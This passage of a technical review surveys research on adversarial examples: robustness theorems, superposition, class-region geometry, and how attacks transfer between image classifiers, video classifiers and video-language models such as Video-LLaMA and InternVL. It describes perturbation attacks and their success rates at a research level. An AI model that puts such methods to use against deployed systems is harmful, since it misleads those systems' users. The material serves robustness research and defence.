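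Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, state more exactly when a robust classifier can exist. Their first theorem gives a necessary condition. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of at most δ when an attacker can move each input by a distance ε. Then at least one class must have all but a share δ of its members in an exponentially small part of the space, a region of volume at most C · exp(−nε), where C depends on the classifier.

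The second theorem adds a separation condition, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small region and be impossible to tell apart. If each class has its own region that contains all but a share δ of its members, and at most a share γ of any class lies within 2ε of another class's region, then there is a classifier with an error rate of at most δ + γ under attack. Roughly, this classifier gives a class's label to everything within ε of that class's region. Pal and colleagues also construct a class packed so tightly around one point on a sphere that its density has no maximum. Shafahi's bound gives no useful limit for this class, and a single flat cut separates it robustly from the rest.

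The theorem does not show how to find such a classifier. Training may produce a network that gives a class's label to a region with far more dimensions than the class itself has, and Salvatore and colleagues base their explanation on this possibility.

Whether real photographs satisfy the first condition is something that researchers can at least estimate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30, and AI-generated pictures sorted by which of ten generators had made them. They drew the smallest box around each class, with its sides along the directions in which the pictures vary most and least, and computed

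λ = −ln(volume)/n.

The typical side of the box is e^(−λ) of the brightness range, so a class that filled the cube would have λ = 0. For the seeds, λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side shrank from 45% of the range to 5%. For the food, λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27, and for the generated pictures, from 1.28 to 2.70.

If these boxes are roughly right, the inevitability theorem doesn't cover small changes to such pictures. At λ = 2.91, its guarantee would begin only with changes averaging about 245 of the 255 brightness levels. But the estimates are rough. Each class had only a few hundred to a few thousand original pictures, and the researchers added rotated, cropped or otherwise modified copies to reach at least 30,000. At 96 × 96 pixels, 30,000 pictures barely outnumber the 27,648 dimensions, so the box may miss much of the real variation, which may explain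 some of the growth in λ. On the other hand, a box is bigger than the class inside it, which biases λ downwards. Either way, the correction would have to be enormous for the theorem to cover small changes.

The researchers could not test whether the classes are also far enough apart, because the calculation is intractable for real images. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that concentration alone likely does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

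### The same pictures at four resolutions

Real images might still become easier to attack as their resolution rises, whatever the reason. Earlier studies usually compared small pictures of digits with large photographs of other things, so they could not separate the effect of image size from that of subject. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same original images to squares 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels wide. They combined four network designs with four kinds of training or defence: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising. With three image collections and four resolutions, this made 192 networks.

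For each network, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would fool it on each picture, then recorded the size that was enough for 90% of the pictures. The table gives this size for the most robust network at each resolution, converted here from mean squared error to brightness levels. For the targeted rows, they averaged over all the labels an attacker might choose.

| Collection and attack | 64 px | 128 px | 256 px | 400 px |
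|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, untargeted | 6.59 | 2.55 | 2.19 | 1.68 |
| Seeds, targeted | 12.88 | 4.65 | 3.23 | 2.51 |
| Food, untargeted | 4.53 | 3.11 | 2.37 | 1.92 |
| Food, targeted | 8.53 | 5.54 | 4.06 | 3.11 |
| Generated, untargeted | 2.15 | 1.56 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Generated, targeted | 4.00 | 2.35 | 1.03 | 0.91 |

The changes needed to fool a network became smaller with every step up in resolution. The food pictures give the cleanest comparison, because the same network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at all four sizes. On these pictures, all 16 combinations of design and defence also became easier to fool at every step.

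The linear argument predicts that the change per value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, a factor of 6.25 between pictures 64 and 400 pixels on a side. On the food pictures, the measured factors ranged from 2.2 to 5.3. On the generated pictures, the factor for an undefended ResNet-50 was 11.5. So the √n rule gets the direction of the effect right but predicts its size poorly.

One of the four designs raises a further doubt. It uses CLIP, an image network that always receives 224 × 224 pixels, so the system resizes every picture to that size. The network's input therefore stayed the same size as the pictures grew, yet the change needed to fool the undefended version on the food pictures fell from 0.51 levels to 0.20. The extra weakness in this design must come from something else, perhaps the finer detail in the larger pictures or the attacker's wider choice of pixels to alter.

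Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the space, the structure of real images or the design of the networks.

### What it costs to choose the wrong label

A targeted attack has to reach the region of one particular label, which may be a small part of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that in high dimensions this adds little. If every label has at least a share V₀ of the cube, the attacker needs an extra distance of only about

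√(ln(1/V₀)/π).

If the 400 labels of Kinetics-400 had equal shares, the extra distance would be 1.38, or about 0.9 brightness levels per value for one frame and 0.16 for 32 frames. The extra distance stays the same as the input grows, so the change to each value shrinks. However, the theorem also requires classes to have a bounded density, and the researchers' own estimates suggest that real classes do not meet this requirement.

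Their measurements support the claim that a targeted change need not be much larger than an untargeted one, but they give weaker support to the claim that the ratio between the two keeps falling as resolution rises. At 64 pixels, a targeted change had to be almost twice as large as an untargeted one in all three collections. At 400 pixels, the ratio had fallen to 1.5 for the seeds and 1.6 for the food, but had risen slightly for the generated pictures, from 1.9 to 2.0. The researchers suspect numerical error there because the changes are so small. Which network was most robust on the generated pictures also varied with resolution, making the ratios harder to compare.

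Some labels are harder to reach than others. At 400 pixels, the hardest target required a change 1.8 to 2.5 times as large as an untargeted attack did. In practice, attacks could still change any original label to any target label.

### Do longer clips act like higher resolution?

Lengthening a clip from 8 frames to 32 quadruples the number of input values, as does increasing its height and width from 64 to 128 pixels. If only the number of values mattered, the linear argument would predict that changing each value half as much could fool the classifier on the longer clip.

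But neighbouring frames are much more alike than the argument assumes. A still picture repeated 32 times, like one of the enlarged digits, has more values but no more information than the original. A classifier could average the copies and be exactly as robust as it is on one frame. Ordinary training probably would not produce such a classifier, since it did not produce the equivalent one for the digits.

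No one appears to have published a direct test, which would train the same design on clips of different lengths and measure the smallest change that fools it at each length. Plinskiy and colleagues note that time gives an attacker more degrees of freedom, but they report no comparison of clip lengths. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* provides the nearest evidence by comparing three ways of altering every frame. Computing the patterns for all the frames together fooled the classifiers more often than adding the same pattern to every frame or computing each frame's pattern separately, so attackers do gain something from the time dimension.

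Attackers need to change only a small part of a video's dimensions, as the flicker and one-frame attacks on I3D showed. Extra dimensions can even make a black-box attack harder, because the attacker has to estimate the effect of each one. *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (2023) reports that, in a test on C3D with 20 videos, restricting the attack to selected frames and regions raised its success rate to 100% and took fewer queries and smaller changes than altering the whole video.

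A direct test would need to separate the number of values from the information in them. Researchers could train three versions of the same network: one on 8 frames, one on 32 different frames from the same clips, and one on the 8 frames repeated four times each. If the repeated frames made the network as fragile as the different ones did, the number of values would be the cause. Researchers could also keep the clip length fixed and vary how many directions the attacker may use, as *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) does for still images.

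## The explanation from the network's internal representations

High-dimensional geometry allows classifiers to be both accurate and robust, so it doesn't explain why training so rarely produces them. Two recent explanations concern the trained network's internal representations. The first is that the network's layers represent more features than they have dimensions, so changing some features disturbs others. The second is that the network assigns each label, with high confidence, to a vast range of images that no person would label that way. The experiments behind both explanations use still images or artificial data.

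### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the layer's number of dimensions. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that a feature, such as fur or a wheel, corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 20 dimensions can have at most 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can store many more features if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works well as long as each input activates only a few of the features.

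The overlaps cause interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and overlaps a target feature by εᵢ, then the network detects an extra amount of the target equal to

a₁ε₁ + a₂ε₂ + … + aₘεₘ.

Networks can learn to ignore weak readings of a feature. Suppose that 100 features each overlap the target feature by 0.05, and that the network ignores any reading of the target below 0.3. A natural image that activates four of them at full strength adds 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 to the reading, which is too little to activate the target. An attacker who raises all 100 by only 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is enough. Small changes add up across features here, much as they add up across pixels in the linear argument.

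Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that interference could be the main cause of adversarial examples. Interference would explain why the alterations look like noise, since they activate many features whose only connection to the target is that they overlap with it. An attacker could also exploit interference at each layer, so the errors would grow as they pass through the network. Gorton and Lewis also use interference to explain the relabelling experiment. They argue that a new network could learn useful features from the altered images because the attack had activated overlapping combinations of those features.

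### Interventions on toy networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed the link and found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable when superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis built on this with networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct all 100. Because the data are artificial, they know every feature and can measure the overlaps exactly. They can also control the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature is active, since a network stores more features when each one is active less often.

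Researchers trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time, then attacked the networks by changing their inputs by a tenth of the size of a typical input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions.

To test the reverse effect, Gorton and Lewis trained new networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference in the ordinary network was twice that in the robust one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

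In the first experiment, making features rarer changes the test data as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should make the networks look less vulnerable, so it cannot explain the trend. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. Its toy networks receive evidence for several classes, compress it into a smaller number of dimensions and pick the class with the most evidence. The researchers can therefore recompute the correct answer after every alteration.

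When there were as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned to represent the classes at right angles to one another, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes rose.

Stevinson and colleagues also derived what the best attack should look like. Let W be the matrix that compresses the input, and let wₛ and wₜ be the directions that the network reads as evidence for the original class s and the target class t. For a limit on the alteration's total size, the change that most increases t's lead over s is proportional to

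Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ).

In the trained networks, the columns of W roughly match the class directions. The attack should therefore change the evidence for each class in proportion to that class's overlap with wₜ − wₛ. If all the class directions are at right angles, only the evidence for s and t changes, and the attacker can't change the network's answer without also changing the correct one. If the directions overlap, the attacker can also use evidence for other classes. The attacks found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted changes, where 1 means the same direction and random directions average 0.

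The theory also predicts when an attack on one network will transfer to another. When the classes in the training data were unrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to appear together in the data, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

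### Does superposition explain attacks on real classifiers?

Nobody can directly read the features that a real network uses, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to reconstruct a layer's output from a small number of active features. They studied several versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to withstand attacks of different sizes. For a given number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed layer outputs more accurately in the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with more superposition should be harder to reconstruct.

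This experiment changes robustness and measures superposition. It does not show that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 more robust, because adversarial training may change many things at once, and lower superposition may be a by-product. Showing that would require changing superposition directly and then measuring robustness, which Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do in real networks.

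The reconstruction error is also an indirect measure of how much the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other change that could have lowered it, but an adversarially trained network might discard fine detail, so that each image activates fewer features. Its layers would then be easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much as before.

They also counted the active features that the autoencoders found in clean and attacked images. In the last stage of ResNet18, an iterated attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. Interference predicts the larger rise, but an attack that adds many faint patterns to an image could also activate many features even if those features did not overlap.

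Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a more complicated pattern. They also use sparse autoencoders, but measure how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the features. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is 50 when fifty features are equally active, and close to 1 when one feature accounts for nearly all the activity. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

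Adversarial training reduces superposition in some cases and increases it in others, though it should reduce it everywhere if superposition causes vulnerability. In small networks that separated two classes of simple pictures, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it lowered F by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while networks short of capacity cut them.

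This may be compatible with the ImageNet result. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network of similar size has less capacity to spare than on CIFAR-10, and by this rule adversarial training should reduce its superposition. But if networks can become robust while superposition rises, the amount of superposition can't determine robustness in general. How harmful the overlaps are might still matter, since F counts features without measuring how much an attacker can gain from their interference.

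The counts also depend on the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using them only for comparisons. They trained against attacks with limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If these refer to a brightness scale from 0 to 1, even the smallest allows changes of about 25 levels, three times the usual limit on CIFAR-10, so the pattern might differ at normal attack strengths.

Stevinson and colleagues avoid autoencoders by looking only at the final layer, where they can measure the overlap between labels directly from the weights. They trained image transformers with a narrow layer just before the scores. In one example, an attack that changed the predicted label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten labels of CIFAR-10, the overlaps predicted these side effects closely (correlation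 0.89). When it had ten, the correlation fell to 0.16.

Networks without a deliberately narrow layer can show the same pattern. When the researchers increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Attacks also succeeded on the networks with ten dimensions, although the label overlaps there were small and predicted little about the attacks. So crowding at the final layer can shape an attack, but attacks can succeed without it. Interference in earlier layers may still contribute. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. The evidence supports this narrower claim better than the idea that superposition is the main cause.

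### Class regions that fill image space

Salvatore and colleagues leave the hidden layers aside and ask which images a network would confidently give a particular label. If x is an image with D pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the region for class c is

{x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9},

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to c. A person's region for "cat" contains only images that look like cats. If the network's region extends through nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog may be close to an image that the network calls a cat.

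To sample a region, the researchers start from random noise and repeatedly change it to raise the probability of the class until it passes 0.9. They then calculate how the samples vary along D perpendicular directions. If λⱼ is the variance along direction j, the participation ratio is

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

The participation ratio equals 1 if all the variation lies along a single direction, and 50 if it is spread equally over 50 directions. For the regions of an accurate CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. A different method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network's regions and about 20 for natural images.

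CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, gave similar results. The researchers looked for images that scored at least 0.6, about twice what ordinary photographs score with a vague description. The participation ratio was over 135,000 out of 150,528 for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a meaningless string of letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The size of these regions evidently doesn't depend on the prompt having a meaning. The images looked like noise in every case.

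Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, and random images were further from those regions. Even in the most robust networks, the ratio was about 250, far higher than for natural images. Some samples from those networks did look like the right animal, mainly in the classes with the lowest ratios. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions that produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer had ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

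### Does high dimension make a region close?

A toy model links the dimension of a class region to vulnerability by representing the region as an ellipsoid at a random position. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds one-sixth to its expected squared distance from a random image. The squared distance is about 500 when the ellipsoid has very few dimensions and falls to about 50 when it has all 3,072.

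That is still too far for an ordinary attack. A change of 8 brightness levels in every value has a squared length of 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, so the image would have to move about four times as far as such an attack allows. In the model, distance falls as dimension rises, but the model does not predict that attacks will succeed.

A high-dimensional region isn't necessarily large, either. A tiny ball has as many dimensions as a huge one, and shrinking all the samples towards their average doesn't change the participation ratio. Salvatore and colleagues chose the ellipsoid's radii to give its full-dimensional version roughly the volume they estimated for a real network's region, and the remaining distance of 50 depends on that choice.

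Another problem is that the high participation ratio may come from the random noise used to start the samples, rather than from the network. A million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000) = 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 measured for the network. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the reported ratio is over 130,000 out of 150,528, and the same calculation for noise gives about 130,800. If a network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the samples remain mostly noise. A robust network requires larger changes, which can make the samples more alike and lower the ratio.

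The ratio may therefore largely reflect how far the search has to move from its starting point. If so, the fall in dimension and the rise in distance across the 18 networks are not two independent confirmations of the theory. The distance still matters, because it means that ordinary networks have confident errors close to almost any random image. Distances to the "truck" region were slightly shorter when searches started from natural images instead of noise, and they varied between networks in the same way.

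The comparison between networks is also correlational, so adversarial training could make networks robust and shrink their class regions without the shrinkage causing the robustness. The dimension does not determine robustness precisely, either. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratio was 3,016 for "frog", only 44 below the typical value for the network with no robustness.

### An earlier study that found the opposite

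Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, used another method to estimate how many dimensions class regions have. Fort and Ganguli worked on both studies. The method searches a random slice of image space, such as a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, for an image to which the network assigns the chosen class with at least 50% probability. If a slice with few dimensions is enough to find such an image, the class region must have many dimensions.

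By this measure, wider networks and networks trained on more data had class regions with more dimensions. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were also more robust to random noise and common image damage. Salvatore and colleagues later found the opposite for attacks. Both results can be true because random damage is a weaker test than a directed search, but together they show that fewer dimensions do not indicate every kind of robustness.

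Fort and colleagues also found an exception, in which averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension of the class regions. This suggests a better test. Researchers could attack such averages, without using adversarial training, and check whether robust accuracy rises as the dimension falls. If it did not, a smaller dimension alone would not be enough to make a classifier robust.

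Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, change a network's geometry directly. They train one layer at a time, controlling how far apart examples of different classes lie compared with examples of the same class. The resulting networks withstood a single-step gradient attack better than ordinary ones. However, the method shapes the hidden layers rather than the regions in image space, and the main experiments use small networks on handwritten digits and shrunken grey photographs. A single-step attack is also too weak to establish robustness, so the results only slightly support a geometric explanation.

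### Testing the two accounts on video

Neither account appears to have been tested on a video classifier in published work. Interference may be more common in video classifiers than in image classifiers, because a network that mixes frames has to store appearance and movement in the same layers. But the network may also have wider layers or store fewer details of each frame, either of which could make interference less common.

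The final-layer test from Stevinson and colleagues would be the easiest to adapt. Researchers could train versions of a Kinetics-400 classifier with different widths for the layer before the 400 label scores, then check whether the overlaps between actions predict which other scores an attack disturbs. They could also compare robust accuracy across versions with similar clean accuracy.

The participation ratio would be much harder to use. A 32-frame clip at 224 × 224 pixels has about 4.8 million values, and a million clips of pure noise would give a ratio of only about 828,000, because there are far fewer samples than dimensions. Measuring how far a natural clip must move to enter another action's region would take less computation and be more directly relevant to whether an attack can succeed within its allowed perturbation size.

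## Is the fault in the data or in the network?

Some of the explanations so far place the fault in the data, and others place it in the network. If natural images and videos contain fragile patterns that predict their labels, separately trained networks should learn many of the same patterns, and an attack built on one network should often fool another. If the fault lies in the network, its weaknesses should depend on its design and particular weights, and even an untrained network should have them. Researchers have tested both predictions and found each partly right.

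### From image networks to video networks

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, tried to fool video classifiers without using any video network to build the attack. They targeted six classifiers trained on Kinetics-400 from random weights. They built the attacks using four networks trained on ImageNet photographs, so the source and target networks shared no weights, training examples or labels. The alterations disturbed the image networks' internal features and changed each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels, twice the limit in VCR-Bench.

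The table gives the untargeted attack success rate in percent on Kinetics-400, averaged over the six targets. The last column gives the rate for an older attack that was run with the same settings.

| Source network | Main attack | Older attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 75.0 | 41.4 |
| AlexNet | 58.2 | 34.7 |
| VGG-16 | 55.3 | 27.5 |
| SqueezeNet | 54.3 | 28.2 |

Alterations built on all four networks together succeeded 77.9% of the time, and 65.7% of the time on UCF-101.

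Design matters here. All six targets are built on three-dimensional versions of ResNet, and the ResNet image network was the best source by about 17 points. But the other three sources still fooled the targets on more than half of the videos, which is hard to explain if weaknesses belong to one design or one set of weights.

Two details of the attack weaken the result as evidence for fragile predictive patterns. The attack worked best on the middle layers of the image networks, where Wei and colleagues found features similar to those in the video networks, so it may have disturbed general features, such as edges and textures, that most networks learn from any natural pictures. The attack was also untargeted, so its success doesn't show that the alteration carried evidence for a particular wrong action.

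### Transfer between VideoLLMs

Attacks on VideoLLMs have transferred less well. In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked four models that answer questions about short videos. An attack built on one model succeeded on 52% to 69% of the questions that model had answered correctly, but on only 5% to 25% against the other three.

Even those low rates overstate the transfer. An attack built on one model, VideoChat, succeeded 20.7% of the time against another, Video-LLaMA. Yet Video-LLaMA's overall accuracy was 54.2% under this attack and 53.8% without it. The model lost some correct answers and gained about as many, which might happen after any small disturbance.

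Frame sampling is one reason for poor transfer. If two models pick different frames, an alteration confined to the first model's frames may never reach the second. Huang and colleagues measured this with a stronger attack, built on BLIP-2, a model that processes still images and text. The attack succeeded 32.7% of the time on average when they altered only 30% of the frames, and 58.0% when they copied each alteration onto the frames that followed it, so that every frame was altered. Even if the target has the same weakness as the source, the transfer rate can therefore be low because the target never received most of the alteration.

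But sampling can't explain all of the gap. When the researchers spread an attack built on Video-LLaMA over every frame, its average success rate against the other three models rose only from 17.3% to 21.6%. The attack seems to have exploited mostly weaknesses specific to Video-LLaMA.

It is less clear why the attack built on BLIP-2 did so much better. Huang and colleagues credit the attack's use of low-level image features and of the link between pictures and text. But developers often build VideoLLMs from publicly released image networks. If the targets contain the same parts as BLIP-2, or closely related ones, some of the transfer comes from shared weights. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

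Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*, tried a wider range of targets. With some help from an image classifier, they trained a program to generate alterations that mislead InternVL-2.5-1B, a small VideoLLM. They then tested the alterations on seven other VideoLLMs that were current in mid-2025, again with a limit of 16 brightness levels. They altered every frame because they expected models with different sampling rules to miss changes to specific frames.

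They report scores on a video-understanding benchmark instead of attack success rates. The scores fell by 6% to 14%. Aria's fell from 1.60 to 1.50, QwenVL-2.5's from 1.45 to 1.25, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 1.88 to 1.70. (The paper's headline figure of 22.8% is the improvement over the best rival attack, not a success rate.)

The larger InternVL model's score fell by 12%, less than QwenVL-2.5's 14% and about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash's 13%. If weaknesses mainly followed the model family, the InternVL model's score should have fallen the most. The result therefore favours a shared cause, but one with a weak effect, since all seven models kept most of their scores. The models also differ in size, training data and sampling, so we can't tell from this comparison what they share.

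### Varying one thing at a time

A controlled study of still images comes closer to an answer. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 networks to tell real faces from manipulated ones, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated images. They then attacked each network, changing pixels by at most 8 brightness levels, and tested the altered images on the other 59. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of attacked and tested networks for each attack.

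The researchers compared pairs that matched in the other respects, so that they could estimate how much each shared property added to the success rate. The answer depended on the attack:

- Under AutoAttack, sharing the exact design had the largest effect, 22.3 percentage points.
- Under an attack that optimises the alteration to survive small rotations, shifts and noise, sharing the pretraining added 21.3 points and sharing the training images added 19.0, more than sharing the design did.

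One possible reason is that an alteration that must survive small shifts can't rely on one network's sensitivity to exact pixel positions, so it has to use sturdier patterns that come from the data. Mamede and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, whether data or design matters more depends on the attack, because different attacks exploit different weaknesses in the same network.

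Average transfer was low, at 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the other attack, partly because many of the sources were poor matches. An attacker who could pick the best source and attack for each image would succeed 64.5% of the time, even without sources that had the target's design or its full set of manipulated training images. This is an upper estimate for the sources tested, because making those choices requires knowing the results in advance. It still shows that networks can share many weaknesses even when average transfer is low.

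*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives another reason not to expect strong transfer by default. It reports that ordinarily trained classifiers showed almost no similarity in where they were sensitive to attack, and that attacks transferred weakly between them. Adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive in similar places, even when their designs differed.

### Networks with no training data

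Two recent theorems show that random convolutional networks, which have learned nothing from data, can also be fooled by inputs chosen to fool them. This suggests that fragile patterns in the data are not the whole cause.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a network that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output. They fix an input x with n values, draw the weights at random and prove that, with probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step changes the sign. For an input whose values are mostly not close to zero, the length of the step is at most about

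C‖x‖/√n,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input (the square root of its summed squared values) and C is a constant that depends on the network's design but not on n.

The argument compares the size of the output with its slope. With high probability, the output is at most some fixed number a, and its gradient has a length of at least some fixed number c. The gradient also changes by no more than c/3 within a distance of 2a/c. Moving that far in the direction that brings the output towards zero therefore changes it by at least

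(2a/c) × (2c/3) = 4a/3,

which is more than a, so the sign flips. The required distance stays the same as n grows, while the length of the input grows with √n.

For a frame with 150,528 values, 1/√n is 0.26%, and for 32 such frames it is 0.05%. The bound in each case is C times that percentage of the input's length, and the theorem does not specify the value of C.

The theorem applies only when the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and each layer is not much wider than the one before. The activation function, which each layer applies to its outputs, must be smooth. This excludes ReLU, a very common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero. Every layer, including the input, must also have enough channels, which are the separate values stored at each position. A colour frame has only three channels, and practical networks often expand these to dozens in the first layer,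 so the theorem does not directly cover ordinary video classifiers.

An earlier theorem, in Daniely's *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025), covers other designs but guarantees less. It allows ReLU if the number of layers is fixed. For activation functions that are symmetric around zero, only the first layer must be a random convolution, and the rest of the network can have any depth and width. The proof shows that a small alteration exists but gives no method for finding it. The alteration's size relative to the input is on the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of channels at each position, not the total number of values. The alteration is therefore small when there are hundreds of channels, but with the three or four channels of a colour picture, the bound is larger than the input and so is not useful.

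These results count against a purely data-based explanation. The networks had no training data, so they had learned no predictive patterns for an attacker to reverse. Having many inputs and random weights is enough to make a network's output unstable.

It is unclear how much this explains about trained networks. A random network's labels are meaningless, so changing one is not an error in the usual sense. Training could also increase the output's distance from zero faster than it increases the slope, which would make the network more robust. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured an increase in sensitivity after training, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't do this reliably.

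Random weights also fail to explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks with independently drawn weights have unrelated gradients, so an alteration that changes one network's classification should barely affect the other. In the simplest case, where each score is a linear function of n input values with random weights, the second score would typically change by only about 1/√n as much as the first. Something must align the gradients of trained networks for attacks to transfer as often as they do, and shared training data is an obvious candidate.

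An attack can also transfer between networks without using a predictive pattern, because the data can shape a fault inside both networks. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks transferred when the structure of the data led networks to arrange their overlapping features in the same way.

### Blind spots of one set of weights

Transfer can also help sort individual attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish attacks that change predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. They train four more networks with the same design, data and procedure as the attacked one but different random starting weights. If an altered image also changes the average output of these four, the alteration probably uses features that all five networks learned, but if it barely changes that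 average, it is probably a bug.

Their measure divides the change in the four networks' average output by the typical difference between natural images of the original and the new class. A value of 1 means the networks respond as if the picture belonged to a different class, and a value near 0 means their output hardly changes. The table gives the results for a targeted attack on a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. The last column is the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.05.

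| Limit, brightness levels | Robust accuracy (%) | Share of bugs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 32.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. At a limit of one level, bugs make up 23.1% of successful attacks with a cutoff of 0.01 and 64.3% with a cutoff of 0.10. With all three cutoffs, the share of bugs falls as the limit rises.

Blind spots can still matter at 8 levels, because an attacker who may change each value by up to 8 levels can still use every blind spot that a 1-level change can exploit. The table shows only which weakness this attack used, and the network may have had others. Crawford and colleagues suggest that gradient attacks favour predictive features once the limit is large enough to change them.

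Two further tests support the distinction. The researchers altered images to fool one network without affecting the other four, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. The attacked network returned to the original label for 86% of these images. With ordinary attacks at the same limit, it kept the attacker's label 95% of the time. Bugs therefore seem to occupy small, isolated regions, while alterations of shared features survive the same random changes.

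The second test used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at one level from 51.4% to 9.2% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the smallest change needed to alter the shared features stayed at about 3.3 levels per value. A change in training can therefore remove much of the weakness caused by bugs without removing the weakness caused by shared features.

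The method may overstate the role of the data, because all five networks have the same design. If every ResNet-50 had a weakness that no transformer shared, the measure would count it as a feature of the data. Comparison networks of several designs would help separate the effects of the data from those of the design.

Crawford and colleagues themselves conclude that the features a network learns depend on how it processes its input as well as on the dataset. They trained an ordinary network on images rebuilt to carry only robust features, and attacks at 8 levels still cut its accuracy to 2.0%. Only 6.4% of the successful attacks were bugs, so most used features that separately trained networks had learned from the supposedly robust images.

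### A mixture of causes, and how to measure it in video

The evidence is compatible with an account in which both the data and the network are at fault. Many inputs and ordinary starting weights make a network sensitive to changes in many directions. Training on similar data then leads separate networks to rely on some of the same fragile patterns, so attacks on those patterns transfer between them. A shared design or shared pretraining makes the networks' weaknesses more alike. Other sensitive directions are specific to one set of weights, so attacks that use them fail on other networks.

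The account doesn't give the size of each share for video, and the CIFAR-10 percentages are a poor guide. Those images are tiny compared with a video clip, and video classifiers differ in how they combine frames.

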